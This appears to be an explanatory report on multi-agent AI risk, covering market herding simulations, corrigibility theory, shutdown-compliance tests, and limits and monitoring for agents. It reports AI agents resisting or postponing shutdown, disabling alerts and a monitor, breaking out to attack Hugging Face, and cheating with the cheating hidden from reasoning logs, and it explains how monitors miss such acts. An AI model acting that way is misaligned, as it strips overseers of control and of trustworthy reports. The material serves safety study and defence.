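*ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N*

Adding agents shrinks the part divided by *N* but leaves *ρσ*² unchanged. Ross and colleagues put *σ*² at 0.021 and *ρσ*² at 0.010, which makes *ρ* about 0.48. On those figures, the quirks of a thousand such models would cancel out only about as well as those of two independent models.

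More capable models had more similar leftovers, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause. Their data don't fully support this conclusion, because seven models make only 21 pairs, at most four of which share a developer, and weaker models may look more varied only because their answers are more erratic.

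Similar behaviour can also be beneficial. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models relied more on fundamental value than people do and did not reproduce the large bubbles that people create. Other simulations, however, have produced large bubbles with some models.

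Prices went wrong when Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary, which claimed that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline set by the random traders. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured obedience. But something similar has happened with real trading algorithms. In 2024 a typing error in an earnings report from Lyft, the taxi-app company, made a forecast improvement in profitability ten times too large. According to Frazier, algorithms bought quickly and the shares rose 60% before people caught the mistake.

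Wang and Saxena simulated the market for a thinly traded share to measure how many agents it takes to cause a crash. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. The researchers released a fake headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company. With agents that imitated a DeepSeek model, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200 and every run with 300 or more. The 200 agents held 60,000 shares between them. Selling twice that many over ten minutes in the same market lowered the price by only 2.6%, but the agents each sold everything in a single order, all within four minutes.

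Mixing models from three companies did not prevent these crashes, because all three models usually sold on the headline. Mixing did reduce the fall in the simulated repeat of 2010, from 17.3% to 12.8%, since one of the models did not sell merely because prices were falling. Varying the agents' timing worked better against the fake headline. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs instead of all of them, but 600 agents still caused one in 97%. So Cowen's variety helps only when the models respond differently to the event, and nobody can know in advance which event will occur.

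All of this comes from simulations. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes the Bank of England's joint experiments on herding, which were still under way in June.

### Interaction outside markets

There is much less evidence about other kinds of work. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining answers each time. Errors can build up along a chain of models, but this decline was slow, nothing like a crash. Some of the loss may be harmless, since a humorous version for teenagers can reasonably leave facts out.

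Hammond and colleagues also draw on theory. A single Q-learning program settles on the best strategy under modest conditions, but several learning at the same time can cycle through strategies without settling. In some mathematical models, chaotic behaviour becomes normal as the number of learners grows. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos among the most advanced AI systems, and most of the research used small, abstract games.

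Otherwise, writers mostly rely on thought experiments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an imaginary market with a few energy suppliers and many shopping agents. The agents all switch to the cheapest supplier, which raises its price, so they all switch again. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies each calculating that demand is lowest at 2 a.m., so they all turn on their customers' car chargers at the same moment.

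Both stories depend on a shared signal that the agents' own actions change, such as the price in a financial market. Agents that process expenses at separate firms mostly have no such signal, however many of them there are. The need for a shared signal is probably the most important condition on the premise about interaction, and warnings about the number of agents tend to leave it out.

OpenAI's agents gained a shared signal by using a package server as a message board. Nearly all of the agents in the July attack also ran on one model, so the premise fits them fairly well. But they cooperated knowingly, whereas the trading programs of 2010 had no means of cooperating and produced their combined effect by accident.

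### What an exchange can do that an office cannot

A trading program can only place, change and cancel orders. The exchange sees every order on its own book, can stop everyone from trading and can cancel trades afterwards, as US exchanges did in 2010.

An agent that can write and run programs has no such short list of possible actions, and no single organisation sees everything agents do. Chiodo and Müller point out that there is no comprehensive register of the algorithms in use, so developers often cannot find out which other systems their own will interact with. The number of possible interactions also rises much faster than the number of systems. Forty agents make 780 pairs, and 80 make 3,160. Chiodo and Müller want registers, licences and compulsory monitoring, partly to keep that number down.

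Many of an agent's actions are also hard to undo. Share prices recovered after the 2010 flash crash largely because the companies were still worth about as much as they had been that morning, so buyers had a reason to return. But if an agent leaks medical records, a firm cannot make them private again.

Limits also affect trading algorithms and AI agents differently. When an exchange rejects an order from a fixed program, the program tries another way to make the trade only if somebody has written a rule for that. An agent may treat the rejection as a problem to solve, as GPT-5.6 Sol usually did with the barriers in OpenAI's office tests. Learning programs like those in the collusion experiments fall in between, because they can discover strategies that nobody wrote but can carry them out only by trading.

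### Carrying a price band over to an office agent

Market rules need adjusting even for AI agents that trade. Wang and Saxena added the US price band to their simulated market, and it never paused trading in 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average at the centre of the band fell along with the price.

A different rule worked much better. It froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for the model to respond, and cut the average fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. But it also halted 400 Gemini agents unnecessarily, an average of 2.4 times in a calm hour. An automatic order to sell after a 3% loss made the falls far worse. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, one wave of selling set off the next until the price had fallen by more than half.

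Suppose the office manager's expenses agent can also send emails and pay claims from the firm's bank account. To copy the price band, the firm would have to find an equivalent for each part of the band.

| Part of the rule | In the share market | For payments | For emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | The price | Pounds paid per hour, and payments to new payees | Messages per hour, new recipients and the contents of attachments |
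| What to compare it with | The average over the last five minutes | A budget that a manager has approved | Past traffic for the counts, and a person's or a monitor's judgement for the contents |
| What happens at the limit | No trades outside the band, then a pause | The bank or payment system holds the money | The mail system holds the message |
| Who can measure it | The exchange | The firm and its bank | The firm and its email provider |

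Payments are the easier case because the amounts are numbers that a bank already records. But the firm should not copy the moving average, because a gradual rise could go undetected. If the agent paid out 4% more in each five-minute period than in the one before, it would never break a 5% limit, but after five hours it would be paying out more than ten times as much. A fixed budget avoids this, though the manager needs to allow for the end of the month, when forty departments claim at once.

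Emails are harder to control, because no single number measures the harm they do. An agent that emails the payroll to a stranger has sent only one message, well within any sensible hourly limit. A person or another model has to check the message's contents and recipient. A price band is dependable largely because it requires no such judgement.

Pausing an agent can also do more harm than pausing trading. A share order can usually wait five minutes safely, but an agent might be stopped after it has cancelled an old standing payment and before it has set up the new one. Still, a short delay on every payment to a new payee would be useful because it would give the firm time to cancel. This is probably the closest thing an office has to an exchange's power to cancel trades.

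If the bank holds a payment, the agent might split it into smaller ones or email the accountant and ask them to make it. So the firm would have to limit all the money leaving the account, by whatever route, and keep the agent from changing that limit, much as European trading firms must do with their hard blocks.

Some harm would be invisible to any one firm. Suppose agents at 500 companies run on the same model and all accept the same fake invoice for £900. Each payment is within its firm's limit, but the fraudster collects £450,000. The fraudster's bank could spot the pattern if it counted first-time payments to a new account. The model's developer might spot it by comparing activity across customers, though that comparison could raise privacy problems. Breeden said in June that regulators used to ask mainly whether each firm could use its models well, but now also have to ask whether the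 financial system can observe and contain what the models do together.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for a whole economy of agents. They would respond to signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a surge in the creation of new tools. Responses could range from higher fees or slower service for a few agents to a pause on all non-essential activity until the problem had been classified and, if necessary, contained. The proposal assumes that the agents work inside a contained economy where someone can measure these signs. Such an economy would provide much of what an exchange provides, but someone would first have to build it and persuade firms to use it.

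Owning the venue where agents interact is not enough either. OpenAI ran the server where its agents met, but its staff let the test continue after recognising the message board. An automatic limit on traffic to the server might have worked better because it would not have depended on anyone judging how serious the messages were.

### Whether the comparison exaggerates the danger

The comparison with trading algorithms works well for agents that trade, bid or shop on shared prices, and the simulations suggest that automatic limits outside the model would prevent much of the damage. Extending the comparison to every large population of agents exaggerates the danger. Schneier on Security's imaginary cascade requires a long series of failures, each setting off the next in a different industry, and nobody has produced evidence of how likely that is. None of the incidents disclosed in 2026 was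 a flash crash, and most of the agents involved acted alone or cooperated on purpose.

In other respects the comparison understates the danger. The 2010 crash was obvious to everyone watching, and most of the lost value returned within the hour. A company that expects its agents to fail like that will prepare for a brief, visible accident and buy a fast shutdown mechanism. OpenAI's agents were active for weeks while people misjudged what the agents were doing, and they copied private code, which nobody can undo. For an ordinary office agent, understating the danger is the more serious error, because a fast shutdown mechanism does nothing until a person or an automated system triggers it.

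## What makes a system correctable

An off switch is more dependable if the agent has no reason to interfere with it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave this idea its usual definition. A corrigible, or correctable, system:

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault;
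- stays correctable as it changes, and builds only helpers that are correctable too.

A correctable system must do more than obey a stop command. An expenses agent would not be correctable if it stopped whenever the manager asked but edited its log so that the manager never thought to ask.

### Why a score of zero matters

Suppose the expenses agent is an optimiser that scores 1 for a finished sheet and 0 otherwise, including when the manager switches it off. If it keeps running, it has a 90% chance of finishing, and there is a 20% chance that the manager will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 0.9, or 0.8 if the effort lowers its chance of finishing to 80%. Either way, the agent does better by disabling the switch, even though survival isn't part of its goal. This is an example of the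 general argument about instrumental goals.

Giving the agent a score, *c*, for shutting down is the obvious repair, but it can fail in two ways. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.72 + 0.2*c*. If *c* is below 0.4, the agent still does better by disabling the switch for 0.8. If *c* is above 0.9, it does best by pressing the switch itself. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both failures. The second is more dangerous than it sounds, because an agent that scores highest when shut down but cannot reach the switch might do something harmful so that people will press it.

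When *c* is between 0.4 and 0.9, the agent has no reason to do either, but this safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering. If it loses nothing by disabling the switch, only *c* = 0.9 works. The right value also changes as the agent works. Once it has found two of the three receipts, its chance of finishing might be 98%, and 0.9 is then too low.

Soares and colleagues also argue against adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the penalties don't cover. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

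### Making the system indifferent

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a payment that adjusts itself. Let *N* be the score for normal work and *S* the score for shutting down properly. The agent receives *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* + *f* if somebody does, where

*f* = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if somebody presses)

The formula gives a separate value of *f* for each action the agent considers before it knows whether anyone will press the button. Whatever it does, it expects the same score with the button pressed as without, so it will not give up even a little of its score to change the chance of a press. After a press, *f* is fixed, and the agent can raise its score only by shutting down properly.

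This solves the switch problem but creates others. Suppose the agent writes a helper program to search for receipts, and can save a second by leaving out the helper's off switch. A helper that cannot be stopped lowers *S*, but *f* rises to compensate. The agent therefore leaves out the switch, however much harm the helper might do after a shutdown.

The agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a device that presses its own button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and *f* guarantees the same 10 if the button is pressed. The agent therefore builds the device. More generally, it has a reason to take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they fail.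 The paper concluded that no proposal yet met all the requirements.

### Learning from interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied how an agent may learn to avoid being stopped if people keep stopping it just before it earns a reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes their solution. An agent is safely interruptible if being interrupted does not teach it to prevent or seek interruptions.

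Q-learning, the method used in the trading simulations, already has this property. A similar method called Sarsa does not, because its update uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning's uses the highest estimate in the new situation.

Suppose a delivery robot can get a reward of 10 by going down a corridor or 7 by taking a back route. In the corridor, a supervisor stops it half the time, and it then gets nothing. Nobody stops it on the back route. Sarsa averages the 10s and the 0s, values the corridor at about 5 and learns to take the back route. Q-learning still values the corridor at 10, because carrying on would have been the best action there, so the robot keeps going where the supervisor can stop it. A programmer can fix Sarsa by having it learn from the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

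Language models learn by methods that look more like Sarsa. If an attempt scores 0 because a supervisor stopped it, the training scheme described earlier makes everything that led to the stop less likely. That could include the agent stating plainly in its chain of thought what it was about to do. Leaving stopped attempts out of the update should remove most of this pressure.

Safe interruptibility covers only what an agent learns from interruptions. An agent that can plan and knows what an off switch does may have a reason to avoid being switched off even if no one has ever interrupted it.

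### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a system that is designed to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Switching off has a utility of 0.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. A human who knows the true value will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to the human is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. Leaving the human able to switch the system off therefore raises the expected value by 6, which is the expected loss that the human prevents.

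If the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten, deferring is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 5.7. Deferring remains better than acting at once until the human is wrong about 46% of the time. But the human's choice has to depend on what the action is worth. If the switch went off at random, the system would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to preserve it.

| What the system believes about the action | Act at once | Defer to a human who is always right | Defer to a human who errs one time in ten |
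|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.7, −20 with probability 0.3 | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Certainly worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| +10 with probability 0.99, −20 with probability 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

A system that is certain its action is worth 1 gains nothing by deferring, and loses 0.1 if the human can err. The last row is more worrying. That system will bypass the human because it expects 9.7 from acting and 8.9 from deferring. If the true probabilities are those in the first row, it is badly overconfident, since the action is really worth 1 and deferring would have been worth 5.7. So the incentive to defer disappears when a system underestimates its chance of being wrong, which is when people most need the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. They add that an underconfident one will be ineffective, and that making a system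 more deferential reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

Sometimes a system should override the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident system might treat the manager the same way as the toddler.

A system can also be uncertain about how to achieve its goal but not about the goal itself. Soares and colleagues describe a system whose programmers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and study people's reactions to find out, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. The switch also has to be the system's only way to learn the action's value. Otherwise, the system might do better to disable the switch, learn the value another way, and then decide for itself.

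The game has only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave games with more than one to future work. Suppose a payment would leave the manager 20 worse off and the finance director 30 better off. A system that adds up these effects has a reason to ignore the manager's objection, because the total gain is 10. A system that obeys anyone who objects would be stopped by mistake more often as more people could object. If 40 department heads each wrongly and independently stopped one good action in a hundred, about a third of all good actions would never happen. The firm has to decide whose objections count, because making the agent more uncertain doesn't settle that.

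### Missing preferences and ranked objectives

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that the difficulty does not depend on any particular scoring rule. The theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* apply to agents that meet a few ordinary-looking conditions, such as having consistent preferences and not caring for its own sake whether anyone has interfered with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen if it is off.

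Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument ignores how the request itself can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. Similarly, an agent asked to shut down learns that people think something is going wrong, and if it cares about what they want, it may then prefer to stop. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict catastrophe, but it assumes that the agent already cares enough about people's wishes, which developers cannot yet confirm by examining its internals.

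Thornley proposes removing the preference. The agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would prefer a correct sheet to a wrong one after an hour's work, but have no preference between one hour's work and two, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Cullen, Thornley and others used this principle to train simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. They scored each agent on how evenly it chose between the possible run lengths, and on how many coins it collected relative to the maximum possible for the length of its run. The agents came close to the maximum score on both measures.

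Thorstad argues that this has a serious drawback. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or ten in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets ten. An agent that chooses each length half the time averages 5.5, but still gets the maximum score for usefulness because it collects as many coins as possible for each length. A firm would not want an expenses agent that was as likely to stop after one receipt as after three, so the method would need a way to distinguish a shutdown from a job that takes longer.

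Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead ranks the agent's objectives. From highest to lowest, they are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Each has its own score, and the weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for failing a higher-ranked objective. Suppose the agent has only the first and last objectives. It gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, and the task can add or subtract at most 0.1. Acting without approval then lowers its score by 2, while the task can raise it by at most 0.2.

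For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy under these weights always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone. The result for many decisions allows for errors in learning the five scores and puts an upper limit on the chance of a violation. But the required safety margins can hold only if the agent values a reward one step later at less than a ninth of the same reward now. If it values the later reward at a tenth, the limit for a ten-step task is about a billion times the error (measured against those margins), so the result guarantees almost nothing unless the scores are nearly perfect. Agents that do a week's work take far more than ten steps and cannot be that short-sighted. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* accepted the formal result but saw much the same difficulty in building a real AI that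 is suitably short-sighted about the safety objectives.

Nayebi also proves that a correctable system is not necessarily beneficial. People can stop such a system, but they still have to recognise when to stop it.

### What language models do when told to stop

In the best-known tests of 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With instructions to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions put shutdown above everything else.

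Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions that gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. All three models they tested, including o3, complied every time, even after reading that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied every time when the request came after they had finished the problems.

The DeepMind team concluded that the models had faced two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. They argued that a drive to survive should have been strongest when a replacement was on its way, and should have persisted after the maths was done. Other researchers reply that an instruction to allow a shutdown is not very ambiguous, and that a model which resists because its task is unfinished does so for the same reason as the optimiser that predicts a score of zero.

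Both sides think the unfinished task explains most of the behaviour, but they disagree about what to expect from later models. An agent's other goals matter much less if developers can reliably put "stopping comes first" into words. But if each new kind of interference needs its own instruction, developers will always miss some.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates two studies as weak evidence for self-preservation. One put 16 models in fictional crises where harmful action was the only way to keep pursuing their goals, so the models may have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve or playing a role. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tests a small model that chooses between "keep" and "stop", likewise cautions that choosing "keep" does not show that the model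 has a motive to preserve itself.

A later test deals with ambiguity about who is asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents at work, inserted a request to stop and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8% of cases when repairing open-source code, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers' work.

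Without the signature check, the models complied less often. On the command-line tasks, refusals rose from 0% to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller open model. In most of these cases the model simply carried on working. Some of this caution is useful, because anyone can write "stop immediately" in a file that an agent will read. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding such requests in the task's data. Fable 5 wrongly stopped in one of 32 runs and Qwen in none, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rarely refused a genuine request, stopped in 26. A firm needs to give its agent a way to recognise the manager, because an agent that anyone can stop is easy to sabotage.

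Ambiguity does not explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, though these made up less than 1% of all responses in those sessions. Some may have been attempts to comply, since in nearly a fifth of all failures in the sessions the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In other cases, the model's stated reason was that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that instructed it to stop as a reason to hurry.

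GPT-5.6 Sol was among the most obedient models, failing to comply in at most 0.3% of cases in each setting, yet it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping on request is only one part of Soares and colleagues' definition, and a model can do it very reliably while also doing things that nobody would have approved. The test also begins only when the request arrives, so an agent that had persuaded its manager not to send one would get a perfect score.

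### Training for correctability

Developers mostly use reinforcement learning to train models to accept correction, as they do for other good conduct. People, or another model working from written principles, score the responses. Nayebi mainly criticises this method for merging every aim into a single score. If a grader gives 1 point for stopping when asked and 3 for finishing the job, a model that carries on earns more. Developers can give stopping more weight, but the method doesn't guarantee that stopping will outweigh everything else in a case the graders never saw.

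There is some evidence that such training can make things worse. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, in which models with more training from human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The models were answering questionnaires, so the study doesn't show how they would have acted.

Max Harms, a researcher whom Wilbin interviewed, would make correctability the only objective. Developers would reward a model for behaviour such as shutting itself down or giving up power. They would not train it to be harmless or to hold moral values, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. This would remove the conflict that Nayebi's ranking has to manage. But a model with no values of its own would have no reason to refuse a clerk who asked to see everyone's salaries, unless it could tell that the clerk wasn't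 authorised to ask.

How well any of this training works depends on whether it carries over to situations the developer did not include. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a reason for pessimism in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Suppose a model has learned some set of rewards that fits its training perfectly, and all such sets are equally likely. It then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or move to any of nine states it can keep returning to. For every set of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of those states gives another set that fits the training equally well. If the model cares enough about the long term, shutdown is no longer best under the new set. There are nine such swaps, so the model has at most a one in ten chance of shutting down.

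Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the sets are equally likely, because it would mean that training places no limits on what a model does in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one.

Experiments support Thorstad on this. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used single questions and answers to train models to argue against their own shutdown. It then tested them in 36 new scenarios, including replacement and deactivation, in conversations of up to eight turns. The trained attitude carried over, and its strength depended on how the training answers were written. In one conversation that a judge rated 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued its case clearly but did not refuse or deceive anyone. Acceptance of shutdown can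 probably carry over from short examples too, though this experiment did not test that.

However, the carry-over is uneven. Qwen failed to comply 13 times as often on the command-line tasks as on the code repairs, although the requests to stop had the same wording. A developer who had tested it only on code repairs would have estimated the failure rate at under 1%. All three sets of tasks involved software, so they are weak evidence about agents that pay invoices or run experiments. The models were also pursuing goals set by the task, and might respond differently to a request that conflicted with a goal learned in training.

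## Limits, monitoring and the power to stop an agent

A model that stops on request in one kind of work may keep going in another, so a firm also needs safeguards that don't depend on what its agent has learned. Limits come first, because they make some actions impossible. The firm then monitors for trouble among the actions that remain possible. When a monitor raises an alert, somebody has to decide whether to stop the agent, stop it if necessary, and repair any damage.

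These safeguards are more dependable if the agent cannot change them. If the expenses agent can edit the file that contains its spending limit, the limit holds only until the agent has a reason to raise it. The OpenAI agents that disabled alerts and a monitor in October could do so only because they had access to the software involved. After July, OpenAI added controls meant to stop programs in its research systems from changing their own network restrictions.

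### Limits on access, money and actions

An agent is safest with only the permissions it needs to do its job. The expenses agent needs to read the receipts folder and edit a copy of the sheet, but it doesn't need access to colleagues' mail or the payroll. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps on a much larger scale. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data or to its models' weights, the internal numbers that make up a model. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

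Indirect internet access is easy to overlook, as OpenAI found when its agents reached the internet through the package server. OpenAI now bars its riskiest work from both direct and indirect internet access, except through a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content.

A hard cap limits the damage from actions the agent is allowed to take. If the bank lets the agent pay out at most £2,000 a day, and somebody checks the account every five working days, the agent can lose at most £10,000 before anyone looks. Daily checks would reduce that to £2,000, and so would a cap of £400 a day, though the firm might then be unable to pay its staff's claims on time. The cap also has to cover all the agents together, because if forty departments each had an agent with its own £2,000 cap, the agents could pay out £80,000 a day.

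Any barrier can fail, so OpenAI recommends several that work independently. If, for illustration, an agent has a one in 100 chance of getting past each of two independent barriers, its chance of getting past both is one in 10,000. But if both barriers depend on the same password, an agent that finds it gets past both, so the second adds very little. OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network isolation around its riskiest work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of computers.

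Even a success rate of one in 10,000 is not very reassuring for a developer that launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in July. If 20,000 agents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, and an agent that succeeds may be able to show the others how.

Anthropic concedes that before its own incidents it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers who run its models without cyber safeguards to check that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to break out under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and to confirm that the task can be solved. Prompts should contain instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still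 applies if someone has left the connection on by mistake and the claim is therefore false.

### Approval before irreversible steps

Some actions are too risky to leave to the agent but too useful to forbid. The firm could let the expenses agent prepare a payment to a new payee and have the bank hold it until the manager confirms it in the bank's own app. This is safer than having the manager type "yes" to the agent, because the bank doesn't have to rely on the agent to report the answer correctly.

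People who approve many requests tend to approve them by habit. If the agent asks about 200 steps a day and the manager spends a minute on each, approvals take three hours and 20 minutes. After a month in which every request was fine, most managers would probably start approving them without reading them. If the agent needs approval only for steps that nobody can undo, such as paying a new payee or emailing a file outside the firm, it might make five requests a day, and the manager would have time to read them.

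Another model can also check requests before the agent acts. OpenAI recommends a mode called "auto-review" for its coding agents, in which a second model examines any action that needs extra permissions and, if the action looks risky, blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records from July, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. But a reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent, particularly if both run on the same model.

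Habit affects experts too. When Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A firm that has a manager review an agent's requests could also test the manager by occasionally inserting a bad one, as airports do when they add images of weapons to baggage scans.

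### What a monitor can catch

Limits and approvals leave many ordinary actions unchecked. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent incidents like the one in July as agents become more capable.

A monitor can examine what an agent does, what it writes in its chain of thought, or the activity inside the model. The system described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) examines all three. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning, and the most serious cases go to people.

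Monitors also have to consider actions together. An agent might have permission to copy a file, rename it and attach it to an email, but together those steps could send the payroll to a stranger. After a series of incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards to assess what a whole sequence of actions would lead to.

Monitoring is difficult mainly because serious cases are rare. In an invented example, a company runs its agents a million times a day, and ten of those runs are serious. Its monitor catches 95% of the serious runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten true ones. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each takes about 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

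| Monitor | Serious runs caught per day | False alarms per day | Hours of review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 168 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 168 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 18 |
| As in the top row, plus a second automatic check that removes 95% of false alarms and 5% of true ones | 9.0 | 50 | 10 |

If the company catches 99% of serious runs instead of 95%, it finds one more every two or three days, while cutting false alarms to a tenth saves 150 hours of work a day. The second check saves even more time, but the company then misses about one serious run a day instead of one every two days.

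With the original monitor, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time, so this habit is very easy to form.

Large groups of agents are easier to catch than single ones. If detections were independent, a monitor with only a 1% chance of detecting each of the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had a 99.9% chance of detecting at least one. They probably weren't independent, because nearly all the agents ran on one model and shared methods, but the company would still have had far more than one opportunity to notice the attack.

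OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covers (running models, as opposed to training them). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing this is. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, for example, monitoring would add about 10% to its total inference cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* therefore overstates the cost when it calls it "a fifth of the machine".

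### Whether reasoning logs will stay useful

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only while the text is a reasonable guide to what the agent is doing. If training rewards or punishes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of the scoring, but this is difficult. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused it to be included in a fraction of its training runs. In April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software, partly to make this mistake less likely.

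When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the cheating was often missing from its reasoning logs. A monitor that reads only reasoning would therefore already miss a good deal, and it might miss more in future.

This is a strong reason to monitor actions as well. If the expenses agent opens a colleague's mailbox, the mail server can record that, whatever the agent writes about it. The agent's reasoning is most useful as an early warning, because the agent may write about a plan before it acts. A company that could no longer use the reasoning would have less time to respond, but it would still have the server's records.

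### Evidence from the July intrusion

After the intrusion, OpenAI examined how its safeguards would have performed by building a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get in ChatGPT.

Much of this large effect may come from the standing instructions, which work only if the model follows them, so the effect is not evidence about barriers. A hundredfold reduction might also be too small in a large test. As a crude comparison, it would turn 700 attackers into seven, and a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

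OpenAI also estimates that its late-August monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the monitors were not running on those tests. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

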